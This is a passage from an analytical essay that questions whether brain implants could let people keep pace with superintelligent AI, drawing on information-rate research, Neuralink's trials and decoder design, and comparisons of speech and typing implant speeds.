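Nick Bostrom, who later sat on the Asilomar panel with Musk, had raised a related objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant from computers outside the body, with less expense and risk. The eye already takes in nearly ten million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. More data would not make people think or learn much faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. Those parts make up most of the brain, so upgrading them would amount to building an artificial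 general intelligence, and anyone who could build one would not need to implant it in a person.

Bostrom was mainly writing about input, and Musk could reply that he had always said output was the worse problem. Zheng and Meister's work extends the objection to output. Bostrom also pointed out that each brain develops its own format for storing ideas. This is a problem for output as well as input, because a thought leaving the brain has to be put into a form the computer can interpret. When people search for words, they are largely trying to put their thoughts into a shared form.

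### What the ten bits leave out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure of 10 bits per second omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Counting those would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He and Andrew Pruszynski have since made the same objection in a published comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise. It is a fair correction to any claim that the whole brain runs at 10 bits per second. It does little to support Musk's case, because he wants a faster way for people to tell an AI what they think and want, and people don't consciously decide which muscles to tighten to stay upright.

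Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, question whether the rate is fixed. They point out that earlier findings of a constant rate came from simple choices, such as which button to press. When people tracked a target continuously, they used more information to correct their errors as the task got harder. People may therefore often process information below their maximum rate because the task does not require more. If so, 10 bits per second would not describe their rate well at every moment, but a rate that rises with effort can still have an upper limit.

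Matt Angle's reply is the most interesting, partly because he concedes so much despite having a commercial reason to want bandwidth to matter. He runs Paradromics, which develops high-data-rate brain implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he estimates how much information the body can convey. If 14 major joint groups can each take ten positions, and the positions can change ten times a second, then describing a person's posture takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second, which is at least ten times what the mind seems to use. He adds that if people do act at under 100 bits per second, a 1959 telephone modem could carry everything a whole-brain interface decoded about what someone wanted to do.

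Angle defends fast implants on other grounds. An implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to find the few bits that matter, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture of a car to read the few characters on its number plate. He also argues that people care about more than the decisions they make. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop for a dog. Each throw expresses one bit. A paralysed player could send that bit to a robot that makes the throw, but would miss most of the fun.

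Both points are sound, and they justify building high-bandwidth implants for people who have lost movement or sight. But Musk's argument is about keeping up with superintelligence, which depends on how fast people can make decisions, and a richer experience of basketball would not help with that.

### Three meanings of bandwidth

Much of this dispute comes from using one word for several quantities. Boxuan Jiang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University separates them in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). Interface capacity is how much neural signal an implant can record or deliver. Decodable neural information is how much a computer can extract from that signal. Musk's case depends on a third quantity, the rate at which a person can use information or confirm it as something they mean to express. Jiang calls the assumption that this rate will rise in step with interface capacity the "BCI I/O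 myth".

Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does. An implant that read 1,000 neurons perfectly might therefore collect up to 10,000 bits per second from someone whose choices still amounted to only about 10 bits per second.

Jiang expects gains at first, because an implant can bypass an injury, save the effort of moving, and use prediction to reduce the number of selections a person has to make. After that the returns should diminish, because the limit becomes how fast people form and confirm intentions. Confirmation matters in language, for example, because a decoder may pick up words the user is reading silently or has decided not to say, as well as words the user is about to say. More electrodes will detect more of all these words, but the user will still have to choose among them.

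A defender of Musk could answer that an AI might learn a lot from signals that nobody confirms. Jiang notes that an implant could pick up emotion, fatigue and the brain's response to an error. An AI that noticed its user's unease before the user put it into words might serve that user better. This seems to me the best remaining argument for very high bandwidth, but it changes the link's purpose from helping the person tell the AI things faster to helping the AI learn about the person.

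### What would show a faster stream of thought

Jiang leaves open whether people form plans or meanings in their minds faster than they can express them. Existing measurements can't rule this out, because they all come from people using ordinary bodies. An implant could settle the question if the experiment ruled out some simpler explanations.

Zheng and Meister would be wrong about the limit, and Musk would have his faster stream, if a healthy volunteer who speaks and types normally could compose new text through an implant at 100 bits per second for ten minutes. At one bit per character, that is 1,200 words a minute, more than seven times the pace of a comfortable presentation. Testing someone without an injury would show that the implant had added speed rather than restored it. Ten minutes would yield 12,000 words, too many to produce in a short burst. The experimenters would have to choose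 the topics on the spot, so that the volunteer could not prepare, and count only the information that the brain signals added to what the software could have guessed. Afterwards, they could change some of the sentences and see whether the volunteer noticed.

However, the volunteer could not check the text while sending it. At a reading speed of 238 words a minute, checking one minute's output would take about five minutes. If people have to read everything before they approve it, they can confirm only about 20 bits per second, however fast they think. To go faster, they would need a quicker way to know that the words were theirs, or would have to send them unchecked.

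Another test is whether an implant would let someone think in parallel. Zheng and Meister hold that people can pursue only one line of thought at a time. If someone with an implant could compose a letter while working through an unrelated problem, without slowing down on either, that would be evidence against their claim even if neither task went faster than usual.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because a poor decoder and a slow thinker would both produce little text. Jiang's distinctions help tell them apart. If better implants kept extracting more information from the brain while the amount that people confirmed stopped rising, the connection would no longer be a plausible explanation for the limit. If both kept rising together well past the rate of speech, Musk would have been right that people's fingers were limiting them.

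## What implants can do, and whether they could arrive in time

In April 2017 Musk told Wait But Why that Neuralink hoped to sell a device for people with severe brain injuries in about four years, or around 2021. He thought healthy people might be using one in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. By late November 2026 Neuralink had implanted its device in a little over 30 people, all as part of its research, and had no product on sale.

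### From rats to a pivotal trial

*An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019) gave the first detailed account of Neuralink's hardware. It had up to 3,072 electrodes on 96 flexible threads, each thinner than a hair, and a robot to sew the threads into the brain. In tests on rats, 87 per cent of the robot's insertions succeeded. In a version with 1,536 channels, about 46 per cent of the channels picked up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal.

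The rats' implants sent data out through a USB-C cable, and the largest version used 750 milliwatts. An implant sealed inside a person can use only about 70 milliwatts before it risks warming the surrounding tissue by more than 1 °C, according to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). This limit helps explain why the N1, Neuralink's wireless implant for people, has 1,024 electrodes, a third as many as the device in the white paper.

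Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, received the first N1 on 28 January 2024. Ashlee Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine describes how a surgeon removed a disc of his skull and the robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that he controlled a cursor at 4.6 bits per second in his first research session, a record for a BCI, and later reached 8.0. In the weeks after surgery, a number of the threads pulled out of his brain, and his rate fell to about 2. It climbed back to about 8 after engineers rewrote the software that interpreted the signals.

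Live in the Future's *421 Electrodes Just Outperformed 1,024* reports that 85 per cent of the threads retracted. If that is right, about 150 electrodes were enough for 8 bits per second, which supports Jiang's point that an implant's capacity differs from its user's output. Neuralink took steps to prevent retraction in the second participant, including placing the threads deeper, and reported none. According to Neuralink's update on his progress, he was moving a cursor within five minutes of connecting.

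Musk said in mid-2024 that more than 1,000 implants were achievable in 2026, according to Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that the company had 21 participants in January 2026. On 25 November, Neuralink reported "30+" when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, its first pivotal trial. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study on which a company bases its application to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would finish.

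The medical product is therefore more than five years late. LINK is for people with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), as Dent (2026) also reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. ALS gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Healthy people have no lost function to regain, so surgery on them would need a separate justification, and Musk's date for them will almost certainly be missed too.

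### How spikes become a cursor movement or a word

To move a cursor, the user tries to move a hand that no longer responds. The implant and the computer then do the following:

1. Electrodes pick up the voltage changes that nearby neurons produce when they fire. These are so small that engineers measure them in millionths of a volt.
2. A chip amplifies the voltage and samples it thousands of times a second. The chip in the white paper took 19,300 samples a second on each channel and stored each one as a 10-bit number.
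3. Software picks out the spikes. Neuralink found that a lenient filter, which lets through a false spike about once every five seconds, works better than a strict one that misses real spikes.
4. The implant reduces the recording to a summary, such as the number of spikes on each channel in the last few hundredths of a second, and sends that by radio.
5. A program called a decoder converts the summary into a movement. The simplest kind uses a weighted sum, v = b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …, where v is the cursor's horizontal speed, b is a constant, n₁ is the number of spikes on channel 1, and w₁ is how strongly that channel's activity goes with moving right. A second sum gives the vertical speed.
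6. The cursor moves, and the user watches it and corrects its course.

The decoder learns its weights during calibration, when the user attempts movements that the computer already knows. The weights go out of date because the signals drift. Neuralink has reduced this problem by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, as the Russian site SecurityLab reported in October 2026. Some users now need about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

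Speech decoding begins the same way, but the user tries to speak and the electrodes record from brain areas that control the mouth and throat. The decoder estimates which speech sounds the user is attempting, and a language model then finds the most plausible sentence. If the signals fit "pain" and "rain" equally well, the model will select "pain" when the preceding words are "I'm in".

### From 200 million bits to eleven

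At the white paper's sampling rate of 19,300 samples per second, with 10 bits per sample, an N1 with 1,024 channels would produce about 198 million bits per second. Sen and colleagues give a rounded figure of 200 million, but they say only about 1 million bits per second leave the head by radio.

Heat accounts for the difference. Tissue can tolerate 70 milliwatts, but a sensible designer would use only half of that and give the radio about a third of that half, or roughly 10 milliwatts. A conventional radio link like the N1's uses about 10 billionths of a joule per bit, so 10 milliwatts can send a million bits per second. Neuralink once challenged outsiders to compress the data 200-fold without losing anything. Later analysis put the limit below tenfold, because much of the recording is random electrical noise, which can't be compressed. The implant therefore has to discard most of what it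 records.

The last reduction is much larger. Neuralink's best result, which SecurityLab also reported, is 11.32 bits per second, so the implant transmits about 88,000 bits for every bit of the user's choices that reaches the screen. A better radio could make the decoder more accurate, but the user would still have to decide where to click.

Researchers measure the final rate with a grid of squares, one of which lights up as the target. The usual formula is B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W)/t, where N is the number of squares, C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and t is the time in seconds. On a grid of 1,025 squares, each correct selection counts as ten bits, so the record would require slightly more than one correct selection a second.

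Neuralink says this beats most people without paralysis. Its own engineers score about 10 bits per second with a mouse, and Tesla North gives the usual range as 8 to 10. No outside group has checked the record, and laboratories use different tasks. Even if the record is accurate, a healthy person who switched from a mouse to the best implant would gain only one or two bits per second.

The record is also close to the limit of about 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister predicted. This does not prove them right, because the grid also limits speed by requiring the user to notice each new target before choosing it. Neuralink has restored roughly normal cursor control but has not yet shown that an implant can take anyone far beyond it.

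### Speech and typing

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink released early data from VOICE, its study of people who have lost the ability to communicate. In the first week, one participant with ALS produced 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the company did not describe the task, so it is unclear whether the participant was speaking freely or repeating set sentences. Huxiu adds that the speed could be a peak or an average.

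University groups had reached similar speeds three years earlier. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, but got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reached 78 words a minute that year. Neuralink's result is much more accurate than Stanford's, but no faster than UCSF's.

The strongest evidence that a speech implant can be useful in daily life comes from the University of California, Davis. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used the university's implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. He works full time and needs no researchers present, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026). The words come out in his own voice, according to *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026). Live in the Future reports that he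 speaks at 56 words a minute and has produced nearly two million words. Although he depends on the implant to speak, that total averages only about nine words a minute over all the hours of use, partly because he also browsed the internet and listened to other people.

Implants can also decode typing. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), a Nature Neuroscience paper, two people attempted the finger movements for an ordinary keyboard, and a language model corrected the resulting letters. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster participant reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words, after as few as 30 practice sentences. That is 110 characters a minute, compared with 90 for an earlier implant that decoded imagined handwriting,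 according to Scientific American. Neuralink says that one of its participants has reached 40 words a minute by imagined typing.

The table converts these speeds to bits using Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, at five characters a word.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 | Journal paper |
| Imagined typing, Neuralink | 40 | 3.3 | Company statement |
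| Speech implant, UC Davis | 56 | 4.7 | Journal paper, as reported |
| Speech implant, Stanford | 62 | 5.2 | Journal paper |
| Speech implant, Neuralink | 75 | 6.3 | Company statement |
| Speech implant, UCSF | 78 | 6.5 | Journal paper |
| Thumbs on a phone | 40 | 3.3 | Ordinary use |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 | Ordinary use |
| Comfortable speech | 160 | 13 | Ordinary use |

The best speech implants are faster than typing on a phone but only about half as fast as talking. That is a large gain for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person would do better with dictation. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, which would still be slightly slower than talking.

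Paradromics, the company run by Matt Angle, says its implant transmitted more than 200 bits per second, 10 to 20 times the rates in Neuralink's trials, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The test was in sheep that were not using the implant to communicate, so the figure measures how much information the device can extract from a brain, not how fast anyone can use it. A human test began in June 2026, when surgeons at the University of Michigan placed 421 of the company's electrodes in the motor cortex of a woman who had lost her speech to motor neuron disease, according to Live in the Future. If she communicates at anything near 200 bits per second, that would show Zheng and Meister were badly wrong.

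### Sending information into the brain

Musk's AI layer would also need to send information into the brain. Doctors have stimulated the nervous system with implants for decades. Cochlear implants give deaf people a sense of sound, and deep-brain stimulators treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Sen and colleagues note that most of these devices need only thousands of bits per second, because they receive just settings, such as the strength and timing of a pulse.

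Neuralink plans a device of this kind, Blindsight, which is meant to give blind people some vision. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) lists it among the company's ambitions. Sight is a comparatively easy target because neighbouring points in the visual cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the scene, so an electrode in the right place can produce a spot of light. Engineers have no such map for the kinds of ideas and arguments an AI layer would have to deliver.

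### The pace of implants and the pace of AI

AI has been improving faster than implants. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely in software. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. Neuralink's best cursor rate rose by about 40 per cent between May 2024 and October 2026, from 8 to 11.32 bits per second.

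That comparison is a little unfair to implants, because a cursor rate cannot keep doubling if people themselves have a limit. The number of people with implants is a fairer measure, since Musk's plan depends on nearly everyone having one. The number of people with Neuralink implants rose from one to about 30 in 34 months, doubling every seven months. Getting from 30 people to a billion would take 25 more doublings, or nearly 15 years at that pace. At the slower pace of 2026, when the number rose from 21 to about 30 in ten months, it would take about 40 years. Even if implants spread as fast as METR's measure is growing, a billion people would not have them until 2034.

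These figures are not forecasts, because trials are small by design and sales could grow quickly once a regulator approved a product, especially with a robot doing the most delicate part of the surgery. But a company cannot sell to the public until it has finished its trials. The main purpose of VOICE is to count medical problems over the 12 months after surgery, and a better implant would not shorten that wait. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI can handle would grow tenfold in that year, from 27 hours to nearly seven working weeks.

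### Whether AI could speed up the implants

Musk's best reply is that AI will also accelerate neurotechnology, as it already has in decoding. Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues trained a general movement decoder on 2,000 hours of neural recordings (*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, 2025). Zhang et al. combined a model of brain activity with language models that process audio, and cut the word error rate from 24.69 per cent, for the previous method of the same type, to 10.22 per cent (*A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, 2026). Better decoders can improve an implant already in someone's head, as Arbaugh found.

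AI might also help engineers avoid surgery, which would remove the slowest step. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words*, published in June 2026, describes a system that decoded sentences from nine volunteers' brain activity without an implant. The volunteers were typing the sentences at the time, so the system did not let them communicate any faster. But a device that people could put on would spread far more quickly than one that requires a hole in the skull.

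More capable AI could presumably do much more, such as designing radios that waste less heat or finding out how the brain stores ideas. But an AI that could solve most of neuroscience might already be the AI that the implant was supposed to prepare people for. For Musk's plan to work, AI must be good enough to transform brain implants, but not yet beyond human control, for long enough that people can test the implants and have them fitted. There could be such a period if AI passes through human level gradually, but Musk told the Asilomar panel that this passage might take days.

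A deliberate slowdown would help only if it were long enough. The few months that Bostrom hoped for at Asilomar would make no difference to implants. The three years that Hassabis suggested for verifying a system might be enough to complete a pivotal trial and begin treating patients, but not to reach the healthy public. Governments and companies would probably have to hold AI back for a decade or more to allow that, and if the world could agree to wait that long, it would have much less need of the implants.
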